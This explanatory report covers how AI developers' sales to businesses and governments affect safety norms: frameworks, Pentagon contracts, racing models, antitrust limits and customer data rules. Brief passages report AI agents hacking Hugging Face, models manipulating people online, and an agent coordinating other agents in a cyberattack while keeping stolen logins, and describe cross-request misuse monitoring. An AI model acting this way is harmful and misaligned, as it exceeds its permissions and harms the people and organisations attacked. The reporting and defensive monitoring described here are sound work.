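# How commercial and government deployments give AI developers influence over safety norms

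## Who buys advanced AI, and what a safety norm is

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The leading American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX). They earn money through deployment, which means making a model available to the public, businesses or governments for real use. Some of them, Anthropic most openly, hold that a careful company can use its commercial position to raise safety standards across the industry. Some critics think that customers and rivals put pressure on the developer instead, and others object to a private supplier setting such standards at all.

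### Customers and sales channels

The market for advanced AI is young. Anthropic sold $41 million worth of services in 2023, its first commercial year. Its sales rose to $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025, and $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

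Businesses supply most of that money. They use the models for coding, accounting and other office work, and many pay by the token, a short fragment of text. Usage fees from business customers made up roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on these buyers. Consumers mostly buy subscriptions. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a guide for investors, lists the basic paid plan at $20 a month.

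Governments buy in two capacities. Civilian agencies want much the same services as businesses do, and in the United States the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing body, pools their buying power. Armed forces and intelligence services want some of that too, plus things no business asks for. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude. (The US Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" means the same body.)

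The US government paid for the development of many earlier military technologies, whereas commercial industry has funded most AI, and for civilian purposes. The military therefore has to attract suppliers that could do without its business. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement rules.

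Some of these sales are for high-stakes deployments, where an error or misuse could kill people, take away their liberty or disrupt critical services. The type of customer does not reliably indicate the stakes. A general's staff may use a model to edit memos, while a private company may use one to defend a power grid.

A developer may sell its model directly, through a website or an interface that lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. A cloud company may also resell it, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's Claude. As Rijo points out, Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, and Google sells competing models. A contractor may also build the model into its own product. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, has put Claude into the tools that US defence and intelligence staff use on classified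 networks.

The sales route affects how much control the developer keeps. Every developer has a usage policy, which sets general rules for what customers may do with its models. It may add usage restrictions, which limit particular uses, to a policy or a contract. It may also keep developer-run safeguards in place after the sale: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of use. The developer can watch for breaches itself when it sells directly to a customer, but it may see very little when the model runs on a classified network behind a contractor's software.

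### What counts as a safety norm

A safety norm is an expectation about how companies build, test, release or use AI. It may or may not be law, but developers other than the first have come to follow it. Some norms are firmer than others, and an argument about influence can go wrong if it shifts from one level of firmness to another.

A safety norm can start as one company's practice. In September 2023 Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a safety framework: a published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the tests and safeguards a developer promises. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological material. Level 2 covered the models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave a would-be attacker little that a search engine would not. Level 3 covers models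 that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and has much stricter requirements. A policy like this becomes a norm if others adopt it.

The next level is a practice common to the industry. Anthropic describes its framework as a model for industry-wide standards and lists it with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit and a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. Companies sign up to these voluntarily, and a company that stops following them mainly risks its reputation.

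A standard contract term is harder for a supplier to abandon, because refusing it means losing the sale. The main example is the "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Close variants use the phrases "all lawful purposes" or "lawful operational use". Amodei reported in February 2026 that the Department of War would contract only with companies that accepted the clause. This norm loosens limits on use, so a standard term is not necessarily protective.

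Law is the firmest level of safety norm. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law that took effect in 2026. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that the company had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and much stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A developer can therefore use its influence to support a law, oppose it, or push for a milder version.

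### When to credit a developer with influence

A developer has influence if its sale, or its refusal to sell, changes how others behave. Nobody can observe how they would have behaved otherwise, so the evidence is nearly always indirect.

Anthropic stopped selling to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. In a separate statement, he called Anthropic the only frontier developer to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control. If that is right, no rival had followed, and the refusal had not yet established a norm, though it may still have been worth the lost revenue. Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing surveillance data, can also be judged by whether other companies followed.

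If a second company publishes a safety framework resembling Anthropic's, it may have copied Anthropic, or both may have drawn on the same outside source. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, with originating the broader approach. Even if the second company did copy Anthropic, that would be evidence for the influence of publishing rather than deployment, because Anthropic could have published the same document without selling anything. Crediting deployment requires some sign that sales contributed to the influence, for instance that customers had begun asking for the safeguard, or that regulators listened because the company was large.

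### The claim of influence and its two rivals

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that many serious dangers may appear only in models approaching human ability, so people who want to study those dangers need access to the largest models. Such models are expensive, and sales help pay for them. If making AI safe proved hard but possible, the company's role would be to "find and propagate safe ways to train powerful AI systems". The paper added that showing safety work to be commercially valuable might lead other developers to invest more in it. *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that commercial success gives the company more impact on "policy issues and industry norms".

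The slogan for this is a "race to the top". Anthropic used it when announcing the 2023 policy, hoping that if other developers adopted similar rules, competition would push them all to solve safety problems. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic lists igniting such a race among its values and says it wants to set the industry's bar and "drive others to do the same". *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* extends the idea to governments, with companies and countries building on each other's frameworks. For such a race to improve safety, buyers have to notice safety and reward it, and rivals have to respond by improving their safety and not just their advertising. Anthropic was also aware of the opposite danger, that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research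 at first, and released it only when it was less far ahead of what the public could already use.

One rival claim is that customers and competitors shape the developer. Herrera and Kahn found that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while the company has promised at least $475 billion for future cloud computing, much of it due regardless of demand. Anthropic therefore has strong reasons to give buyers what they ask for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Sarah Kreps, a technology-policy scholar at Cornell, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test of the company's public mission comes "if and when the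 question of public benefit becomes costly". This evidence shows that Anthropic has reason to give in to these pressures, but not that it has done so. Customer pressure also doesn't always encourage carelessness. Even the sceptical essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that angry customers get unreliable models fixed.

The other rival claim is that a private supplier has no right to decide what a state may do. Someone could accept this and still accept the whole case for influence. Wei and Shu (2026) wrote *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national-security systems, and it bars the product from them. The paper defines "decision sovereignty" as the state's control over six things, including which version of a model it runs, when the model refuses,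 and who approves the final action. A supplier can erode that control without ill intent by building refusals into the model, updating it, or simply being able to withdraw it. Wei and Shu propose treating models as replaceable parts inside a system the state owns. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, but it assumes that suppliers have real power over military customers, which is half of what Anthropic says. Amodei concedes part of the principle. He says military decisions belong to the Department, "not private companies", but he reserves the right to refuse particular uses. The remaining dispute is whether declining to supply something amounts to making the decision.

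### Five signs of responsible development

Every developer calls itself responsible, so the term needs to be defined by things an outsider can at least partly observe. This report uses five: testing before release, the strength of safeguards, security, disclosure of failures, and whether the developer keeps its published commitments.

The important feature of a testing norm is whether a bad result can stop a release. Anthropic drew this distinction in 2023, when it promised to withhold a model at its Level 3 if attacks by expert testers revealed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and contrasted this with a promise only to run such tests. The strength of safeguards is how much skill and effort someone needs to get dangerous help from a model after release. Security means protection against theft and intrusion, especially against an outsider copying the model and running it without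 the safeguards.

Disclosure covers what a company tells people when something goes wrong, and how soon. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and review by outsiders. A promise to report is weaker evidence that a company discloses problems than an actual report of something embarrassing.

A company's commitments are an awkward kind of safety norm because the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the framework after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect the board. This slows revision but doesn't prevent it, and the framework has gone through several versions since 2023. Revision may be sensible in a fast-moving field. But a company can keep every promise currently in force by first dropping the inconvenient ones, so a fair assessment compares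 its conduct with the wording it originally published.

A developer can do well on one of these signs and badly on another. It might test thoroughly but disclose almost nothing, or publish candid reports about a model that thieves could easily steal. A sale that improves one sign may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### US government purchases, 2024 to July 2025

The Pentagon's Task Force Lima studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing it as a continuing investment (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon then made larger purchases of commercial language models through "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts outside the ordinary procurement rules. Bowne had recommended these agreements for attracting commercial AI firms.

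- By mid-2024, Anthropic had begun its earliest federal deployments, in national security. Anthropic gave this rough date in July 2025.
- In late 2024, Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to bring Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, according to Wei and Shu.
- In June 2025, OpenAI won an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Pentagon, which GovCon Wire reported on 17 June. DefenseScoop describes the wider programme, OpenAI for Government, as offering ChatGPT Gov and, for a limited number of national-security customers, custom models.
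- In early July 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear deterrence, announced that it would open Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff.
- On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's appears to be the June agreement. The money was for "agentic" systems, in which a model carries out a task of many steps largely by itself.

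The ceiling means the Pentagon may pay Anthropic at most $200 million under the agreement, which Anthropic said would last two years. Even the full amount would average only $100 million a year, about 2% of what Anthropic earned from all customers in 2025. The contract's value was therefore a small part of whatever influence the Pentagon had over the company.

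## Whether rivals copy the safety practices of a leading developer

A leading developer could spread a safety practice without persuading its rivals that safety matters. Suppose it starts testing whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, and accepts the extra staffing costs and the delay. If the company keeps growing, its rivals learn that the practice is affordable. Researchers, who can move between companies, ask why their own employer doesn't do the same. Customers add the practice to their requirements for suppliers, and regulators find it easier to demand something that a successful company already does. A rival that refuses then risks losing researchers and customers or coming into conflict with regulators, so it adopts the practice too.

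Rivals are more likely to copy a safety practice if a company with large sales follows it, because such a company is better evidence than a research institute that the practice is affordable, and because people are more likely to treat a big company's habits as normal. But rivals may decide that the leader can be cautious only because it is ahead. They may copy its published policy and leave out the expensive parts. If finishing first is valuable enough, they may ignore what others expect of them and hurry.

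### What a lead is worth in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of that last case. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

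A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It therefore has two options:

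- It can accept defeat. The leader's system works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
- It can overtake. Its own system then works with a probability of about s − D, which is worth s − D.

Accepting defeat is at least as good when s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without provoking the second team, so it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D is at least as large as e.

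With a lead of D = 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s = D/e) | Chance of disaster | Value to the rival of accepting defeat | Value to the rival of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match because the leader goes up to the limit. If it went further, say to s = 0.6 when e is 0.5, the rival would get 0.3 by accepting defeat and 0.4 by overtaking, so the rival would overtake, at a safety level of only 0.4.

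A larger lead therefore lets a developer be more cautious. With e at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8. This supports part of Anthropic's case, since sales pay for the research that keeps a company ahead. But a careful company that joins the race adds a competitor, and leads tend to be smaller when there are more teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and e is 1, Armstrong et al.'s formula gives an 83% chance of disaster with two teams and 92% with five. The inputs are made up, so only the direction of the change is informative.

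Knowledge of rivals' progress can also raise the risk. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster falls to 75% if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Frontier developers publish test scores when they release models, so their situation is closer to the more dangerous case.

The race model leaves out most of the ways a safety practice could spread. In it, trailing teams face no pressure from staff, customers, lawsuits or regulators to copy the leader's precautions. The race also has a single finish, whereas AI companies release one system after another and can respond to each other's conduct. The model therefore gives a reason to want a careful company in the lead, but not to expect its rivals to become careful too.

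### When competitors can cooperate

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and buyers make safety failures expensive. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who didn't buy it.

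They described responsible development as a possible collective action problem. Every company would prefer a world in which all of them are careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. In their two-company game, a company gets a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. (This c is a payoff and has nothing to do with capability.) If p is the chance that the other company will be careful, then being careful pays when:

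p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose a careful company gets 3 if its rival is also careful (a) and 0 if the rival cuts corners (b), while a company that cuts corners gets 4 if its rival is careful (c) and 1 if it isn't (d). If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful yields 3p on average and cutting corners yields 3p + 1, so cutting corners is always better, however much the companies trust each other. Now suppose that fines or lost customers reduce c from 4 to 2. Cutting corners then yields p + 1, so the better choice depends on how much a company trusts its rival to be careful, and being careful is better whenever p is above one half.

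A leading developer can raise p by publishing what it does and letting outsiders check. If it is careful alone and still makes money, it can also show rivals that b is less bad than they feared. But it can't do much about c, the reward for taking advantage of another developer's caution, unless its customers or a government punishes the offender.

Askell and colleagues also compared two cases of industries regulating themselves. American nuclear companies had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations than chemical companies had with a programme called Responsible Care, possibly in part because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties. They granted that modelling the problem as a single-round game may make it look worse than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust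 and retaliate against cheats. But they warned that companies may find it hard to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are a good test of imitation because companies publish and date them:

- In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
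- On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework.
- On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.
- In the first half of February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks, and xAI published a draft.

In 2025, METR, the testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks and compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In most of the frameworks, the company names some dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for each. It promises to test for these abilities and, once a model crosses a threshold, to add safeguards and protect the model against theft. It also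 describes conditions under which it would hold a model back.

OpenAI's framework appeared three months after Anthropic's and had a similar design, with graded risk levels and a rule against releasing models above a certain level. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but ARC Evals may also have influenced both companies, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

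Anthropic's sales do not explain this early spread well, because the company was still selling far less than OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's ideas, its researchers' reputations and the lack of an established alternative probably mattered more.

The Seoul commitments explain the later frameworks better than competition does, because four large companies published theirs within about two weeks of each other, as the commitments' deadline arrived. Anthropic may deserve some indirect credit, since its policy already contained some of what the signatories promised, including not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep severe risks below their own thresholds. If so, its influence passed through the governments that got the other companies to sign.

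Several companies copied the general structure but weakened the obligations. Google presented its first framework as exploratory and did not expect to put it fully into effect until early 2025. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not the automation of AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google treated as a danger. xAI's draft applied only to unspecified future models. The company promised a final version within three months but took about six.

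The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities. The grades partly reflect the judges' own opinions, but the gap between the top three and the rest suggests that companies found it easier to publish a safety framework than to match the leaders' practices.

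Law has since strengthened the norm. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with its AI Act, also calls for one. A company covered by the California law can no longer legally abandon the practice, but it still writes much of its framework and can revise it.

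Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, take a less favourable view of how this came about. They argue that AI companies use safety testing and voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y" to steer regulators towards standards that the industry controls. One of their examples is Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which he called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In their view, even a useful test can help a company avoid stricter rules. SB 53 fits both accounts, since it made frameworks compulsory after California had failed to enact a much stronger bill.

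### Clauses that let a company relax

Some frameworks allow a developer to lower its standards if a competitor behaves worse. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's rationale was that it would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and make a serious effort to get the US government to act.

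OpenAI included a similar clause in April 2025. Before using it, the company would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. Within six months, two leading companies had given themselves permission to relax their safeguards, so loopholes as well as safeguards can spread through the industry.

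Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it revised the policy and, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic now promised to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

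Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the company made the change because stopping alone would not help anyone and unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were speeding ahead. The revision weakened Anthropic's promise to stop, but it added a promise of more regular public reporting on risk. The company also separated the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take.

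This resembles the racing model, in which the leader's safety falls as D shrinks. It is also hard to reconcile with a successful race to the top, because Anthropic would have had much less reason to drop its pledge if rivals had made equally strict ones. Anthropic dropped it even though its annual sales had grown more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects one possible defense of Anthropic, that a promise nobody else will match may only hand the lead to a less careful company. He told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His criticism doesn't apply equally to every company or every bill, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Still, a company could have pushed for laws that also bound its rivals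 instead of waiting for them to copy it.

Some people who have worked on safety in the industry describe the same pressure. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He pointed to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to Anthropic models that had manipulated people on the internet. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, which Benton attributed partly to luck. His next job was at METR, so he has a professional interest in outside evaluation, but he also saw Anthropic's safety work firsthand.

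### Releasing cyber-capable models to defenders first

A more recent practice is to limit early access to models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access first to selected technology and security companies and to organisations that maintain important software. The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

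OpenAI did something similar a week later, when it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work, to defenders whose identity and purpose it had checked. But it did so through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February, two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI therefore can't have taken the basic idea from the Mythos release, although Anthropic's announcement may have affected when OpenAI offered the model.

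The two companies also limited access differently. Anthropic began with a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individual defenders. Both faced the problem that a request to find a security flaw looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker, so they could have reached similar solutions independently.

Selective release may spread more easily than a promise to pause because the developer gives up less. It can still sell to some of its most valuable customers, and it avoids being blamed for a wave of attacks. But the protection lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model to everyone. The US government is also now involved in decisions about early access, so later restricted releases are weaker evidence that companies are copying one another.

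### Whether safety-minded staff should stay

Staff expectations were one way a practice could spread, and safety researchers disagree about whether these expectations work from inside a company. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, addressed these researchers in an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepted that they had real reasons to stay, because employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

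Bengio didn't think better leadership would solve this. Chief executives face pressure from shareholders, the need for profit and the race they believe they are in. Each American company claims that it must get ahead because only it will use the technology morally, and all of them cite China. Bengio rejected these arguments because he thought that neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, was ready to build very powerful AI safely. He also didn't expect sufficient regulation in time. He asked researchers to consider joining organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI. He was recruiting for his own organisation, but that doesn't affect whether staff can restrain their employers.

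The strongest reply to the wider movement for quitting and stopping came from the blogger Scott Alexander. His *Against SURA* (2026) coined the abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander would prefer a global pause and thinks people should work for one, but he also wants a plan in case it fails. Under his plan, the safety-minded companies would need the largest possible lead over everyone else. They would agree to pause together for as long as that lead lasted, use their most advanced models for safety research, and release the results just before a careless rival caught up. If the careful researchers had already left, the companies would lack the people to use that time well.

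In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) says companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly monitoring and delays. An AI start-up sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that plenty of talented engineers want jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so if a worried researcher turns down a safety job, someone just as skilled who cares less about catastrophe will take it. He advises people to announce in advance what would make them resign, because resigning over a stated limit will have more effect than refusing to apply.

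That advice depends on staff noticing when a company crosses the limit. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (undated) questions whether insiders can be counted on to speak up, because junior employees may not have access to the most important information, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and the evidence has to be clear enough to convince outsiders.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's plan as a whole. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that the plan sounds gentler than openly nationalist calls to win the AI race but amounts to the same thing in practice. Each group believes it is the good one and concludes that it should go faster. This is a serious problem for the plan, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that will eventually use its lead for safety from one that only says it will.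 The research that builds the lead also brings dangerous systems closer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that a fallback is needed. But he thinks people who resign and raise the alarm help win support for a pause, and that moderate versions of the strategy might help the fallback too. He admits the overall effect is uncertain.

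*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a frontier developer temporarily halt its work on more capable models, move those employees to safety research and products, and resume if others don't follow. The company would lose part of its lead, but the pause would test whether rivals will copy an expensive precaution. Developers wouldn't have to negotiate a common definition of a pause beforehand. Irving thinks the decision to resume would be hard, since the company would have to interpret ambiguous signs of what its rivals were doing.

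Alexander's reply to Bengio is strongest for researchers whose employer would use its lead for safety and who have enough authority to help make that happen. Anthropic's revised policy offers them some support, because it still provides for delay while the company has a significant lead. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and a researcher at a company with no lead over its rivals can't expect much delay.

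### How antitrust law limits agreements

A joint pause would avoid the problem of one company stopping alone, but it is risky under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A company can legally slow down on its own, or copy a rival's safety policy because it independently thinks the policy is wise. But if two companies agree to slow down together, a court might treat this as an agreement to give customers less than they would get under competition.

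An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, supposedly adopted because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. That case was about prices, and a narrow agreement on testing methods would be much easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast companies may improve their products.

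In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies coordinated mostly in public (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

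The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Someone worried about a race would take this as a reason for companies to coordinate, but the subscribers treat it as early evidence that the companies were already coordinating.

The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They argue that companies may not replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". A court would have to decide whether several executives publicly endorsing the same idea amounts to an agreement. Public support for a proposal is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed plan to delay particular models.

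The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Alexander's fallback requires the leading companies to pause together, which is the kind of agreement the subscribers say is illegal. Irving's proposal is legally safer because one company can begin alone, but that company might also attract a regulator's attention if it announces that it will continue only if its rivals join. Copying a competitor's published safeguards carries much less legal risk. Antitrust law therefore favours influence by example, although Anthropic's experience suggests that example is weakest when a precaution is expensive.

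Amodei had already written that the government didn't need to take part in discussions between companies, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed common federal safety requirements, but said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

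## Whether business customers and consumers reward safety

Customers can push several developers towards the same safeguard without the developers agreeing to adopt it. If a hundred banks each refuse to buy a model unless its supplier encrypts their data, every supplier that wants their business has a reason to encrypt it, and none risks an antitrust case. But customers mostly ask for things that protect themselves. They have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers, such as one that stops a criminal from using the model to attack somebody else's network.

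### What a purchasing office can ask for

Large companies usually have their security and legal departments examine a supplier before buying from it. They often start with a security questionnaire, which may cover where the supplier stores prompts, which employees can read them and how quickly it would report a break-in. They may also ask for certificates from outside auditors. Anthropic, for example, obtained certification in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling risks, but doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

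The contract then adds obligations. Data-handling terms limit what customer data the supplier may keep or use for training. An indemnity is the supplier's promise to cover the customer's costs if somebody sues over a specified problem. An audit right lets the customer inspect the supplier's records or facilities.

Banks have less choice than most companies about making these requests. In 2023 the main US bank regulators issued joint guidance that lists audit rights, indemnities and confidentiality among the terms a bank should consider when hiring a supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to obtain audit rights over technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Regulators can therefore use their authority over banks to influence AI developers they don't supervise.

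All these requests carry more weight if the customer can leave. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, but Anthropic has been trying to change that. Herrera and Kahn report that the company offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. A customer that signs one gives up some of its bargaining power.

### How customers changed Anthropic's data rules

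Suppose a bank wants its programmers to use Claude on confidential code. Its security department may insist on zero data retention, which means the supplier keeps no prompts or responses after answering. In the summer of 2026, the bank would have had trouble buying Anthropic's best models on those terms. Anthropic required prompts and responses to be stored for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and some other models, according to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026).

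Anthropic wanted the records because a filter that examines one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. An attacker might ask for a network scan, then help reading a settings file, then a script that copies files. A legitimate administrator might make any one of these requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions.

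Anthropic seems to have lost business because of the rule. Mowshowitz lists it among the likely reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular Claude models and a strong competing model from OpenAI.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers in finance, healthcare, law and other fields, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). A public test version followed in November. It works as follows:

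1. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys.
2. Automated monitors search the stored conversations for patterns of misuse across many requests.
3. If they find one, they create an alert that contains none of the prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates.

If a customer buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read customers' conversations, and Anthropic doesn't train models on them.

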